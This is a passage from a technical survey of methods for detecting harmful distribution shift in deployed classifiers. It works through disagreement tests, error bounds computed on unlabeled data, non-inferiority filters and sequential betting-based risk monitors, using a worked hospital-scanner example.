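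Ginsberg and colleagues answer that the way a team trains a model makes it insensitive to some changes, and Detectron trains the disagreeing classifiers in the same way. They trained a network on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees, and it was almost equally accurate at every angle they tested from −5 to 85 degrees. It should be hard for a disagreeing classifier trained on the same rotated digits to contradict the network on a digit at 30 degrees. The argument is reasonable for changes that the training data or the network's design already cover, but it doesn't help with the scanner's grain unless the hospital trained the classifier on images with artificial grain.

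Another of their tests used a model trained on photographs of light-skinned celebrities. Detectron quickly raised an alarm for photographs of celebrities who were not light-skinned. The alarm is a useful warning that the training data were too narrow, but it does not by itself show that the model is less accurate on the new group. Ginsberg and colleagues worry that such alarms could lead a hospital to withhold a model from people it would have worked well for.

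The results for CALD are the best evidence on benign shifts. In a simulation, Nguyen and colleagues moved the inputs along the boundary between two classes, which leaves accuracy unchanged. CALD hardly reacted to a move of 0.7 standard deviations, but it reacted to the equally harmless moves of 2.1 and 7.1. When the researchers made a shift gradually more harmful, detection rose steadily with the loss of accuracy.

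Harmful shift is hard to tell from harmless change on real data. On the Adult Income data, where the shift raises accuracy, CALD raised no alarms, unlike most existing detectors. But on hospital records used to predict readmission of diabetes patients, it raised an alarm on 92% of batches with TabPFN and on all of them with TabICL. Accuracy rises by 2.3 points on those records, so these alarms are false at any tolerance. CALD's statistic responds to inputs moving anywhere, not only into or out of the region where the model is wrong, so Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no monitor of this type can perfectly separate harmful shift from harmless change.

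This conclusion seems right for the whole family of tests. Disagreement tests improve on two-sample tests of the inputs because they ignore some changes that those tests would flag. If the model class is rich enough and the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed, a test that raises no alarm is fairly good evidence of no harm. An alarm means the source data no longer support the model's answers, but the team still has to label some cases to find out whether those answers are wrong.

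### Adding the drop in confidence

Nguyen and colleagues propose a second signal to make CALD's alarms more specific to harm. It is the drop in the network's confidence,

$$\hat\mu = \text{mean probability of the true class (anchor cases)} - \text{mean highest class probability (new cases)}.$$

The two-signal version raises an alarm only if CALD's test does and $\hat\mu$ is above a threshold. Because it can remove CALD's alarms but not add any, its false-alarm rate is at most that of CALD alone for any shift, and it can't detect more harmful shifts than CALD.

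The second signal helps less if confidence and the anchor loss fail on the same datasets. The test on the highest class probability in the table above gives some indication of whether they do, although it uses a different threshold. It raised no alarm on 64% of the diabetes batches, where CALD almost always raised one. On the Bank Marketing data, both tests raised an alarm on practically every batch, so confidence may not help there.

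In theory, $\hat\mu$ estimates the loss of accuracy if the network's probabilities are well calibrated. Nguyen and colleagues assume that both averages are then close to the accuracy on the source, which is not quite correct for the average over the anchor cases. Suppose the hospital's classifier is perfectly calibrated, giving 94% to its answer on every scan and being right 94% of the time. The true class gets a probability of 94% when the answer is right and 6% when it is wrong, or $0.94^2 + 0.06^2 = 88.7\%$ on average. Without any shift, $\hat\mu$ is therefore −5.3 points. In case 2, the error rate rises from 6% to 10%. If the average confidence falls to 90%, $\hat\mu$ is −1.3 points. With a threshold of 2 points, to match the hospital's tolerance, the two-signal version would suppress a correct alarm. The threshold should instead be 2 points above the value of $\hat\mu$ on unshifted batches,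 or about −3.3.

Calibration on the target is a bigger problem, because nobody can check it without labels. The derivation for $\hat\mu$ assumes that the network gives the same answer for every input far from the source, and that its confidence in this answer matches how often the answer is right. If a clinic sends the hospital a new kind of scan and the classifier gets every one wrong with 94% confidence, $\hat\mu$ does not change. CALD's test might raise an alarm about these scans, but the second signal would suppress it.

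## Bounding a classifier's error on unlabeled data

An upper bound shows how high a classifier's error rate could be, which an alarm from a disagreement test does not. Suppose a method uses the labeled source scans and the unlabeled new ones to compute a bound that is at least as high as the true error rate with 95% probability. If the bound is below the hospital's 8% ceiling, the hospital can declare the shift benign without labeling any new scans. If the bound is 19%, the error rate may be 19% or only 6%, so a high bound doesn't prove harm.

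A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the bound is above the ceiling has a power of at least 95%, but its false-alarm rate has no guaranteed limit. Most of the earlier tests limit false alarms when there is no shift but don't guarantee any level of power.

A bound on a classifier's error on unlabeled data needs an assumption about the labels, as does any estimate from such data. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for methods that output a set of possible answers instead of a single one.

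### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the classic bound for binary classifiers. Let $d_S(f,h)$ and $d_T(f,h)$ be the rates at which classifiers $f$ and $h$ disagree on source and target inputs. The proof compares the deployed classifier $f$ with $h^*$, the classifier in some class $H$ with the lowest combined error on source and target.

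1. If $f$ is wrong on a target input, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two differ. So $R_T(f) \le R_T(h^*) + d_T(f,h^*)$.
2. Let $D$ be the largest gap between $d_S(h,h')$ and $d_T(h,h')$ over all pairs of classifiers in $H$. Then $d_T(f,h^*) \le d_S(f,h^*) + D$.
3. If $f$ and $h^*$ differ on a source input, at least one of them is wrong. So $d_S(f,h^*) \le R_S(f) + R_S(h^*)$.

Together these steps give

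$$R_T(f) \le R_S(f) + D + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = R_S(h^*) + R_T(h^*).$$

The term $D$ is half of what Ben-David and colleagues call the $H\Delta H$-divergence. A team can estimate it from unlabeled inputs, but computing $\lambda$ requires target labels. In case 3 of the hospital example, the distribution of images stays the same, so $D$ is zero, and the rise in error from 6% to 10.5% means $\lambda$ is at least 4.5 points. The bound is correct, but the whole increase is in $\lambda$, which the hospital cannot measure. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, if no single classifier does well on both source and target, making the two sets of inputs look alike cannot make the target error small.

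Even if the hospital assumes that $\lambda$ is negligible, the bound is usually too loose to use, because $D$ covers every pair of classifiers in the class, including pairs unrelated to the deployed one. In case 1, where the new scanner harmlessly brightens the images, the share of scans above some brightness level differs by 19 points between source and target. Suppose the class contains the rules "positive if brighter than this level" and "never positive". These rules disagree on exactly the scans above the level, so $D$ is at least 19 points and the bound at least 25%, although the classifier's error rate is still 6%. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) also attributes the looseness to the search over both classifiers in each pair and points to a tighter bound based on a narrower measure, the disparity discrepancy.

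Estimating $D$ from samples adds a large margin. For linear classifiers on ten features, with 5,000 unlabeled inputs on each side and 95% confidence, the published sampling term is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2 \cdot 11 \ln(10{,}000) + \ln 40}{5{,}000}} \approx 0.81,$$

or 81 points. (The 11 is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is.) Their own lemma would justify half of this, but 41 points is still far too much.

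These problems are worse for neural networks. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) reviewed 25 published bounds of this general kind and found that none of the papers had calculated its whole bound. Finding $D$ for a neural network means searching an enormous class, and a search that stops early underestimates $D$, which makes the bound invalid. Only three of the 25 bounds required neither target labels nor an untestable assumption that some term is small, and those three still assume covariate shift and that every input possible on the target is also possible on the source. Breitholtz and Johansson then adapted four bounds to neural networks and computed them for a task with images of digits and one with X-rays. All four exceeded 100% on both tasks. Some fell to useful values after the researchers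 set aside part of the training data to choose the reference point from which the bound measures the network's complexity.

### The disagreement discrepancy

The hospital doesn't need a bound for every classifier in a class, only for the one it has deployed. Rosenfeld and Garg, whose assumption about simple labeling rules came up earlier, keep $f$ fixed and compare it with the true labeling $y$, which they take to be the same on source and target. An error is a disagreement with $y$, so

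$$R_T(f) = R_S(f) + \underbrace{d_T(f,y) - d_S(f,y)}_{\Delta(f,y)}.$$

This is an identity. Its last term, $\Delta(f,y)$, is the disagreement discrepancy between $f$ and $y$, which is the rate at which they differ on the target minus the rate on the source. It can't be computed because it requires $y$ on the target inputs, which are unlabeled.

The method therefore replaces $y$ with the second classifier described earlier, the critic $g$, which training pushes towards the largest possible $\Delta(f,g)$. The key assumption is

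$$\Delta(f,y) \le \Delta(f,g).$$

The argument for this assumption is that the critic was trained to make $f$ look bad, while the true labeling was not chosen that way. Under the assumption, the identity becomes the bound $R_T(f) \le R_S(f) + \Delta(f,g)$. If the critic differs from the hospital's classifier on 1% of source scans and 10% of new scans, the discrepancy is 9 percentage points and the bound is 15%.

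The assumption is nontrivial only if the critic's class is limited, because a class containing $y$ would satisfy it automatically, given a perfect search. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics that take as input either the network's internal features or only its final scores for each class. They train several critics with different settings and keep the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.

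The last term allows for chance. Each labeled source case adds 1 to the total if $f$ is wrong and subtracts 1 if $f$ and $g$ differ, so its contribution runs from −1 to 1. Each target input contributes 1 if $f$ and $g$ differ and 0 otherwise. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only these ranges, then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_T(f) \le \hat R_S(f) + \hat\Delta(f,g) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}},$$

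where the hats mark figures measured on the samples and $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the sample sizes. The factor 4 arises because a source case has twice the range of a target input and the inequality squares the ranges.

### The bound at the hospital

With 5,000 scans on each side and 95% confidence, the sampling term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{25{,}000 \times 2.996}{2 \times 5{,}000^2}} \approx 0.039.$$

With a source error of 6% and a discrepancy of 9 points, the bound is $6 + 9 + 3.9 = 18.9\%$, so the hospital cannot declare the shift benign. More data would not help, because the bound would still be 15% with unlimited samples.

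Even if the critic finds no discrepancy, the sampling term has to fall to 2 points before the bound reaches the 8% ceiling, which takes about 18,700 labeled source scans and as many new scans. The hospital receives only 10,000 new scans between reviews, so it would need about 24,000 labeled source scans. If it has only 2,000, the sampling term stays above 5.4 points however many new scans arrive.

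By comparison, a random audit of about 1,040 new scans would have an 80% chance of showing that the error rate is below 8% if it is really 6%. Much of the difference comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the largest variation the ranges permit. If the critic always agrees with the classifier, the only uncertainty is in the source error rate, and an exact binomial bound on a 6% rate from 5,000 cases is about 6.6%. A sharper inequality could therefore considerably reduce the sample sizes needed when errors and disagreements are rare.

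The discrepancy depends on the kind of shift. Suppose the critic receives only the classifier's final scores, which show whether a scan is type A or type B but do not respond to the new scanner. With unlimited data, the three cases give the following figures.

| | Largest discrepancy | Bound | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: new scanner | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| Case 2: type B rises from 10% to 30% | 20 points | 26% | 10% |
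| Case 3: same images, more errors | 0 | 6% | 10.5% |

In case 1 the bound correctly shows that the shift is benign. In case 2 the critic can disagree with the classifier on every type B scan and on no type A scan, which gives a discrepancy of $30 - 10 = 20$ points. The bound holds but is far too high. In case 3 the bound fails because the true labeling has changed.

### How often the bound held

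Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 sets of images, with shifts such as new hospitals, later satellite photographs and drawings in place of photographs. They set $\delta$ to 0.01. The table gives results for classifiers trained in the ordinary way and for classifiers trained with unlabeled target images but without forcing source and target features to look alike. The last two rows show methods that estimate accuracy without trying to bound it. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases above it equals the source accuracy, then use the share of target cases above it to estimate target accuracy.

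| Method | Average distance from true accuracy | Predictions that did not overestimate accuracy | Average overestimate in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on internal features | 28.1 points | 100% | – |
| Critic on final scores | 15.0 points | 98.9% | 0.1 points |
| Critic on final scores, no sampling term | 8.3 points | 75.6% | 7.2 points |
| Confidence threshold | 6.7 points | 30.0% | 8.4 points |
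| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12.2% | 11.8 points |

The bound almost always held, while the two estimates were too optimistic for most shifts. They overestimated accuracy by more as the true accuracy fell, which makes them least reliable when a warning matters most. Rosenfeld and Garg tried to correct the estimates by shifting or scaling them until they were conservative enough on all datasets but one, then applying the same correction to the remaining dataset. The corrected estimates came close to the intended reliability without reaching it, and were less accurate on average than the bound.

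But an average distance of 15 points is large for a hospital with a 2-point tolerance. On data like these, the bound could rule out a collapse in accuracy, but it could seldom show that an error rate was below 8%. Some of the slack comes from small samples. A few of the shifts had only 68 target images, and that sample size alone adds at least 18 points to the sampling term.

A team can tighten the bound by restricting the critic, as the first two rows show, but a critic that is too restricted can't reach the true labeling's discrepancy. As Rosenfeld and Garg kept fewer combinations of the internal features, the bound shrank and eventually became invalid. They found that training speed gives a partial warning, because critics with enough features quickly learn to agree with $f$ on the source, while overly restricted ones learn slowly. A score based on this speed correlated with the tightness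 of the bound, but it doesn't guarantee that the bound is valid.

The known failure case is domain-adversarial training, the method mentioned earlier that makes a network's features hard to tell apart between source and target. From any critic one can build a rule that guesses "target" wherever $f$ and $g$ differ and "source" elsewhere. With equal numbers from each side, this rule is right with probability

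$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_T(f,g) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - d_S(f,g)\big) = \frac{1 + \Delta(f,g)}{2}.$$

If training has made the features so similar that no such rule is right more than 55% of the time, no critic can have a discrepancy above 10 points, whatever the true error. For these classifiers, the bound from the final scores held in only 75% of cases, and in the rest it overestimated accuracy by 5.3 points on average. The bound from the full features still held in every case. A team can predict when the final-score bound may fail because it knows how it trained its model.

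### Critics that disagree too little or too much

Gradient descent cannot directly maximize a count of disagreements, so critics are trained to minimize a smooth loss instead. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that minimizing the usual losses can fail to maximize the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and a fully flexible critic. The loss in Detectron has the same problem.

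The loss of Rosenfeld and Garg shows how this happens. To maximize the discrepancy, the critic should disagree with $f$ on every input that is more frequent in the target than in the source. Setting the derivative of their loss to zero shows that, with $K$ classes, the critic disagrees only where the input is more than $2(K-1)/K$ times as frequent in the target as in the source. This factor is 1 with two classes, so the loss works correctly, but it is 1.8 with ten. Suppose there are ten classes and a group of inputs makes up 20% of the source and 30% of the target, a ratio of 1.5. The critic should disagree with $f$ on this group and gain 10 points of discrepancy, but the loss leads it to agree, so the bound is 10 points lower than it should be. Marchant and colleagues propose a loss without this flaw, which found a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the settings they tested. This raises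 the bound, making it safer but looser.

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, see the opposite problem in the same region, where source and target overlap. Training there pushes the critic to agree and disagree with $f$ on similar inputs, which they argue makes it more pessimistic than necessary. Their method, overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy, trains another classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. It multiplies the disagreement loss for each target input by the estimated probability that the input comes from the target, so target inputs that look like source data count for less.

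With critics on the final scores and no domain-adversarial training, this reduced the average gap between predicted and true accuracy from 15.3 to 11.9 points on nearly the same image benchmarks plus one set of online comments. The share of predictions that did not overestimate accuracy fell from 98.9% to 93.4%. For some values of $\delta$, the bound failed slightly more often than $\delta$ allows.

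The method also assumes that, within the overlap, $f$ makes no more errors on the target than on the source. Mishra and Liu consider this natural because $f$ has seen plenty of data there. The assumption is false in case 2. Both types of scan are common in the source and the target, so all scans lie in the overlap, and the error rate there rises from 6% to 10% because the hard type has become more frequent. If the critic ignored the overlap entirely, the bound would be 6% plus the sampling term, and with enough data the hospital would declare a harmful shift benign. The guarantee no longer covers this case, but the weights reduce the danger in practice. A type B scan has a 75% probability of coming from the target, so the critic still gains by contradicting $f$ on it.

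### Non-inferiority tests

Medical trials use non-inferiority tests to show that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than a set margin. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini et al., 2025) applies the same idea to classifiers. The null hypothesis is that accuracy on the new data is lower than on the labeled test data by more than a margin $m$. This reverses the harm hypotheses from earlier, so the filter needs evidence that the shift is benign. If the evidence is too weak, perhaps because the sample is too small, the filter returns "inconclusive" instead of "suitable".

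The filter has three steps:

1. It computes 12 signals from the classifier's output for each case, such as the highest class probability and the gap between the top two scores.
2. On held-out labeled source data, it fits a logistic regression that predicts from these signals whether the classifier's answer is correct.
3. It applies the regression to the test data and the new data, and uses a one-sided t-test to check whether the average predicted probability of a correct answer has fallen by less than $m$.

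This needs far fewer cases than the disagreement bound. Suppose the regression gives each type A scan a 96% chance of being classified correctly and each type B scan a 76% chance, matching the classifier's accuracy on both. In case 1, with a 2-point margin and a 5% significance level, about 110 scans on each side give an 80% chance of the verdict "suitable". In case 2, the average falls from 94% to 90%, and the verdict is almost always "inconclusive".

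The filter gets by with so little data because it assumes that the regression stays calibrated on the target, meaning that its average prediction there equals the true accuracy. In case 3 the average stays at 94% while the accuracy falls to 89.5%, so the filter declares a harmful shift suitable. Pouget and colleagues exclude label shift too. They prove that if the regression overestimates accuracy by $\delta_S$ on the source and $\delta_T$ on the target, a test with the margin

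$$m' = m + \delta_S - \delta_T$$

keeps the probability of a wrong "suitable" verdict within the significance level. If the regression is exact on the source but 3 points too optimistic on the new scans, the hospital's margin of 2 points becomes −1, so the predicted accuracy would have to be at least 1 point higher than before.

Estimating $\delta_T$ requires labels from the target. With the 208 readings that an audit needs to detect case 3, the estimate would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, nearly as large as the tolerance. A hospital that has just labeled a random sample can also estimate the error rate directly, so the filter saves labels only if one correction remains valid for many later batches.

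The experiments did not use the correction and set $m$ to zero, so any loss of accuracy counted as harmful. On satellite images from later years and other regions, the filter wrongly returned "suitable" in 1.8% of cases, within the 5% level. Accuracy fell by more than 3 points in about 8,400 of the nearly 29,000 experiments with these images, and the filter never returned "suitable" in any of them. When accuracy rose by more than 3 points, it returned "suitable" more than 80% of the time. These results suggest that calibration carried over well enough to these images. But the experiments combine only 46 sets of new images with three classifiers and many different splits of the source data, so they contain far fewer than 29,000 independent shifts.

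### Testable learning with distribution shift

The methods so far evaluate a classifier that already exists. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study algorithms that learn a classifier and certify it at the same time. The algorithm receives labeled source cases and unlabeled target inputs, and either rejects or returns a classifier. It has to meet two conditions:

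- if it returns a classifier, the classifier's target error is at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$;
- if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, it returns a classifier with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The second condition limits false alarms only when there is no shift, so the algorithm may reject a benign one.

These guarantees hold for any target inputs, provided that the true labeling is the same on source and target and belongs to a known class, such as rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary. The source inputs must also follow a known distribution, such as a standard normal.

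Suppose the true boundary is a line through the origin in two dimensions, and the source data determine its direction to within 1 degree either way. All lines in this range give the same answer except in two narrow wedges, which together contain about 1.1% of the source inputs. If the wedges also contain 1.1% of the target inputs, the learned line can be wrong on at most that share, and the algorithm returns it. If they contain 12%, the algorithm rejects. Like the disagreement tests, this method measures how much the source data leave undetermined, but the wedges account for every line that could be the true one, so a small share of target inputs in them proves that the error is low.

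For more complicated classes, the algorithm compares moments, which are averages of products of the features. It rejects if any low-degree moment differs noticeably between source and target, and otherwise fits a polynomial to the labeled data. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that are close on the source are also close on the target. The computation grows quickly with the number of moments, which is about 4.6 million for 100 features up to degree four. Some classes have no efficient method. For example, Klivans and colleagues prove that certifying a classifier for convex regions takes time exponential in the number of features, whereas ordinary learning is much faster.

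If no rule in the class fits both source and target perfectly, the algorithm's error bound grows in proportion to $\lambda$, the unmeasurable term that also appears in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. Klivans and colleagues show that no algorithm of this type can avoid this dependence. In case 3 the images have the source distribution, so the algorithm has to return a classifier, and the extra errors appear only in $\lambda$.

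A certified classifier can also help check one that is already in use. If the certified classifier errs on at most 3% of target inputs and the deployed classifier gives a different answer on 4% of them, the deployed classifier errs on at most 7%, which is below the hospital's ceiling. Counting these disagreements needs no labels. The certificate is hard to get, because real scans do not follow a normal distribution and nobody knows which class of rules contains the true rule.

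## Tracking a deployed model's error as labels arrive

A hospital that labels a random sample of its scans can measure the classifier's error rate without the assumptions that bounds based on unlabeled data need. The audit described earlier does this with a single test on a sample whose size the hospital fixes in advance. But labels usually arrive a few at a time, and the hospital would like to check the error rate after every batch and act as soon as it is too high, which an ordinary test does not allow.

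### Why daily checks raise false alarms

Suppose the error rate has risen from 6% to exactly 8%, the most that the hospital tolerates, so any alarm is false. Each day the hospital adds the new labels to the old ones, computes a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the error rate, and raises an alarm if the bound is above 8%. On any single day the probability of a false alarm is about 5%. But the observed error rate fluctuates as labels accumulate, so the probability of at least one false alarm grows with repeated checks and approaches 100% if the checks never stop.

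Podkopaev and Ramdas showed this with a stream of zeros and ones whose true mean was 0.6. They computed the usual 90% lower bound, which is the average minus a multiple of its standard error, at sample sizes from 20 to 1,000. At any single sample size, the bound was above the true mean in about 10% of runs, as it should be. But the share of runs in which the bound had been too high at least once so far quickly passed 10%.

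One correction is to split the 5% error budget among the checks. If check number $i$ gets $0.05/2^i$, the shares never add up to more than 5%, however many checks there are. But by day 30 the hospital would need an observed error rate 6.5 standard errors above the limit to conclude that the true rate exceeds it, compared with 1.6 for a single test. The required number of standard errors grows about as fast as the standard error shrinks, so the bound never gets closer to the observed rate. Shares proportional to $1/i^2$ work better and need 4.0 standard errors on day 30.

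Both schemes lose power because they add up the checks' false-alarm probabilities, ignoring that checks often give false alarms together. The data on day 30 are nearly the same as the data on day 29, so if one day's check gives a false alarm, the other's usually does too. In the same simulation, a bound designed for continuous checking was tighter than either corrected bound at every sample size.

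### Testing by betting

The better bound comes from an imaginary gambler who bets against the claim that the error rate is at most $m$. She starts with a wealth of 1. Before each label arrives she chooses a stake $\lambda$ between 0 and $1/m$, and the label then multiplies her wealth by $1 + \lambda(z - m)$, where $z$ is 1 if the classifier was wrong and 0 if it was right. After $t$ labels her wealth is

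$$W_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \big(1 + \lambda_i (z_i - m)\big).$$

At the hospital, $m$ is 8%. With a stake of 0.272, each wrong answer multiplies her wealth by 1.25 and each right answer multiplies it by 0.978. If the error rate is 8%, the average factor is $0.08 \times 1.25 + 0.92 \times 0.978 = 1$, so the game is fair. If the error rate is lower, she loses on average.

By Ville's inequality, if the claim is true, the probability that her wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. Take $\delta = 0.05$, and suppose she stops as soon as she has 20. No stopping rule can turn fair or unfavorable bets into a profit on average, so her average final wealth is at most 1. If she reached 20 more than 5% of the time, the average would be above $0.05 \times 20 = 1$. The hospital can therefore check her wealth after every label and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever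 raising a false alarm.

If the true error rate is 10%, the natural log of her wealth grows by about 0.0025 per label, and her wealth reaches 20 after about 1,200 labels on average. In case 3, where the error rate is 10.5%, she needs about 800 labels, close to the 794 that the one-off audit needed for 80% power. At an error rate of 20% she needs only about 110, whereas a fixed-size audit would still collect its full sample.

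The stake of 0.272 is the best one for an error rate of 10%, which nobody knows in advance. She can estimate it from the labels so far. If $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are their average loss and variance, a common rule is

$$\lambda = \frac{\hat\mu - m}{\hat\sigma^2 + (\hat\mu - m)^2},$$

with zero as the minimum and $1/(2m)$ as the maximum. For an observed error rate of 10% this gives 0.22, and her wealth grows almost as fast. The guarantee still holds, because each stake depends only on past labels.

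### Confidence sequences

The same game can produce a bound on the error rate. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, run one game for every candidate value of $m$ and discard a candidate once the gambler's wealth against it reaches $1/\delta$. With the fixed stake above, 120 errors in 1,000 scans bring her wealth against 8% to about 1,700, so 8% is discarded. If there are only 100 errors, her wealth is about 13 and 8% remains a candidate.

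The remaining candidates form a confidence sequence, which *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines as a series of confidence intervals that are all valid at once over an unlimited period. A 95% confidence sequence has a 5% chance of ever missing the true value, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing it each time somebody computes one.

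Betting bounds are also tighter than bounds from Hoeffding's inequality when the classifier is rarely wrong. If the classifier is wrong 6% of the time, a loss of 1 for each error and 0 otherwise has a variance of 0.056, while Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance, 0.25. Betting bounds adapt to the actual variance, which need not be known beforehand.

### The risk-tracking algorithm

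Podkopaev and Ramdas turn these bounds into a monitor for harmful shift. The operator chooses a loss between 0 and 1, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a false-alarm rate $\delta$, and splits $\delta$ equally between two bounds.

1. From the labeled source sample, compute an upper confidence bound $U$ on the source risk. The sample has a fixed size, so an ordinary bound is enough.
2. After each new label or batch of labels, update a lower bound $L_t$ on the target risk, using a confidence sequence.
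3. Raise an alarm if $L_t > U + \varepsilon$.

If both bounds hold and the shift is benign, then $L_t \le R_T \le R_S + \varepsilon \le U + \varepsilon$, so the monitor raises no alarm. A false alarm can therefore occur only if a bound fails, which happens with probability at most $\delta$ over the whole life of the monitor. This guarantee covers every tolerated shift as well as no shift. For a relative tolerance, the alarm threshold becomes $(1+\varepsilon)U$.

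The choice of lower bound depends on whether the operator assumes that the expected loss is the same for every new case. The betting bound requires this assumption. If the expected loss drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a bound by Howard and colleagues on the running risk, the average risk over all deployment data so far.

### Experiments with the algorithm

Podkopaev and Ramdas first tested the algorithm on their simulation of overlapping clouds, in which the share of class 1 rises from 25% and the classifier errs more often as that share grows. They used 1,000 source labels, a tolerance of 5 points and up to 2,000 target labels, and repeated each setting 250 times. Alarms came more often and sooner as the shift became more harmful. The betting bounds had the most power and Hoeffding's had the least.

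Even with the better bounds, the algorithm will usually miss harmful shifts in which class 1 makes up less than about 53% of cases. The source error is 12.7%, so a shift is harmful once the error passes 17.7%, which happens when class 1 makes up about 44% of cases. The upper bound on the source risk added about 2.5 points, which put the alarm threshold near 20.2%, and the error reaches that level only when the share of class 1 is about 53%.

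They then tested a convolutional network trained on clean handwritten digits (MNIST) on corrupted versions of them, using a tolerance of 10 points. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them was not consistently harmful, but moving them sideways was, although people would barely notice the change. Five separately trained networks gave the same result.

The last experiment used a network that outputs a set of possible labels for a photograph and should omit the correct label at most 10% of the time. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the densest of three levels of added fog consistently triggered an alarm. In each experiment, the monitor distinguished between corruptions that all visibly change the images. A two-sample test on the inputs does not make this distinction.

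### Too few source labels

The upper bound on the source risk can make the monitor useless. Suppose the hospital measured its 6% error rate on 1,000 labeled scans and uses Hoeffding's inequality at the 97.5% level. The bound adds

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 1{,}000}} \approx 0.043,$$

so the alarm line is $6 + 4.3 + 2 = 12.3\%$. If the error rate rises to 10%, as in case 2, the monitor will almost never raise an alarm, however many new labels arrive. With 20,000 source labels the line is about 9.0%.

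The table shows the average number of new labels before an alarm if the error rate is 10% from the start and the gambler makes the best bet for that rate.

| Source labels | Bound on the source risk | Alarm line | New labels before an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Hoeffding | 12.3% | almost never an alarm |
| 1,000 | Exact binomial | 9.7% | more than 50,000 |
| 20,000 | Hoeffding | 9.0% | about 5,800 |
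| 20,000 | Exact binomial | 8.3% | about 2,200 |
| None | Fixed ceiling | 8.0% | about 1,200 |

A hospital that monitors error rates should never use Hoeffding's inequality for the source, because a tighter bound needs no extra labels. Labeling more source scans also helps, and the hospital has to do it only once. The fixed ceiling removes the problem because the hospital no longer compares the new error rate with an estimate. But if the 6% was a lucky result and the true source rate was 7.5%, a ceiling of 8% allows an increase of only half a percentage point.

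### Running risk dilutes new errors

The running risk responds slowly to change, as in the earlier example with 300 good days. If the classifier errs on 6% of its first 10,000 scans and on 10% after that, the running risk takes another 10,000 scans to pass 8% and another 30,000 to pass an alarm line of 9.0%. The lower confidence bound needs still more labels to pass that line, so the hospital could go through three more reviews without an alarm.

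The drift simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas shows the same delay on a small scale. The share of class 1 rises by 10 percentage points after every 200 cases. With a 5-point tolerance, the current error passes the limit after 400 cases, but the running risk passes it only after about 945.

The operator could restart the average at every review to limit the dilution, but each restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm. These chances add up over a year, as they do for monthly tests without labels.

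### Testing the current risk

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the running risk with the risk at each moment. Its null hypothesis is that the expected loss of every case, given everything before it, is at most a fixed ceiling. The betting game tests this directly, even if the data drift or depend on the past in any way. Low loss in the first year can therefore no longer offset high loss in the second, but a short seasonal rise above the ceiling now counts as a violation.

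Changing the hypothesis does not remove the delay. A gambler who keeps a stake of 0.272 against 8% loses almost all her wealth during the 10,000 good scans, and after the jump to 10% she needs about 30,000 labels to recover and reach a wealth of 20. The adaptive rule protects her wealth by setting the stake to zero while the average loss is below 8%. But if that average covers the whole history, she bets nothing for another 10,000 scans after the jump, because the average is still below 8%. The bound that Timans and colleagues give on the detection delay therefore grows with the time before the shift.

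Their practical remedy is a sliding window. If the gambler estimates the stake from the latest 1,000 labels, the average passes 8% about 500 labels after the jump, and she starts to bet. The false-alarm guarantee holds if the window is used only to choose stakes, but not if old rounds are deleted from her wealth, because that also deletes her past losses. Timans and colleagues note that short windows make false alarms more likely.

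They tested the method with a ceiling of 10% on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar photographs, on satellite images from later years, and on sensor data from a naval gas turbine whose compressor was wearing out. Among the methods with a guarantee, the betting test had the shortest delays. Alarms based on the running average came sooner but were often false. That running average had no confidence bound, so the comparison is not evidence against Podkopaev and Ramdas's method.

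Timans and colleagues run a separate test for each possible setting of a model's decision threshold, and recommend updating the model once every setting has failed. The guarantee applies to each setting separately, so it doesn't cover an operator who keeps switching to the best setting that hasn't failed.

### Changepoint detection

A changepoint method starts a new test at every case and raises an alarm when any test does. The test that starts just after the jump uses no data from before it, so earlier cases don't dilute the new errors. In the betting version, the hospital only needs to store one number, the gambler's highest wealth over all possible starting times. Whenever this number falls below 1, the hospital resets it to 1. This is a form of the classic CUSUM procedure.

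With so many tests started, false alarms will eventually occur, so the probability of ever raising one is no longer at most $\delta$. The method instead gives a weaker guarantee that the average run length, which is the average time to a false alarm when there is no harmful shift, is at least $1/\delta$ cases. The usual $\delta$ of 5% guarantees an average of only 20 scans. If the hospital wants an average of at least 100,000 scans between false alarms, the alarm must wait until the gambler's wealth reaches 100,000 instead of 20. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) proves guarantees of this kind for bounded losses without assuming anything else about their distribution.

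The next table gives the average delay after the error rate jumps from 6% to 10% at scan 10,000, with a ceiling of 8%. All the betting tests use the stake of 0.272.

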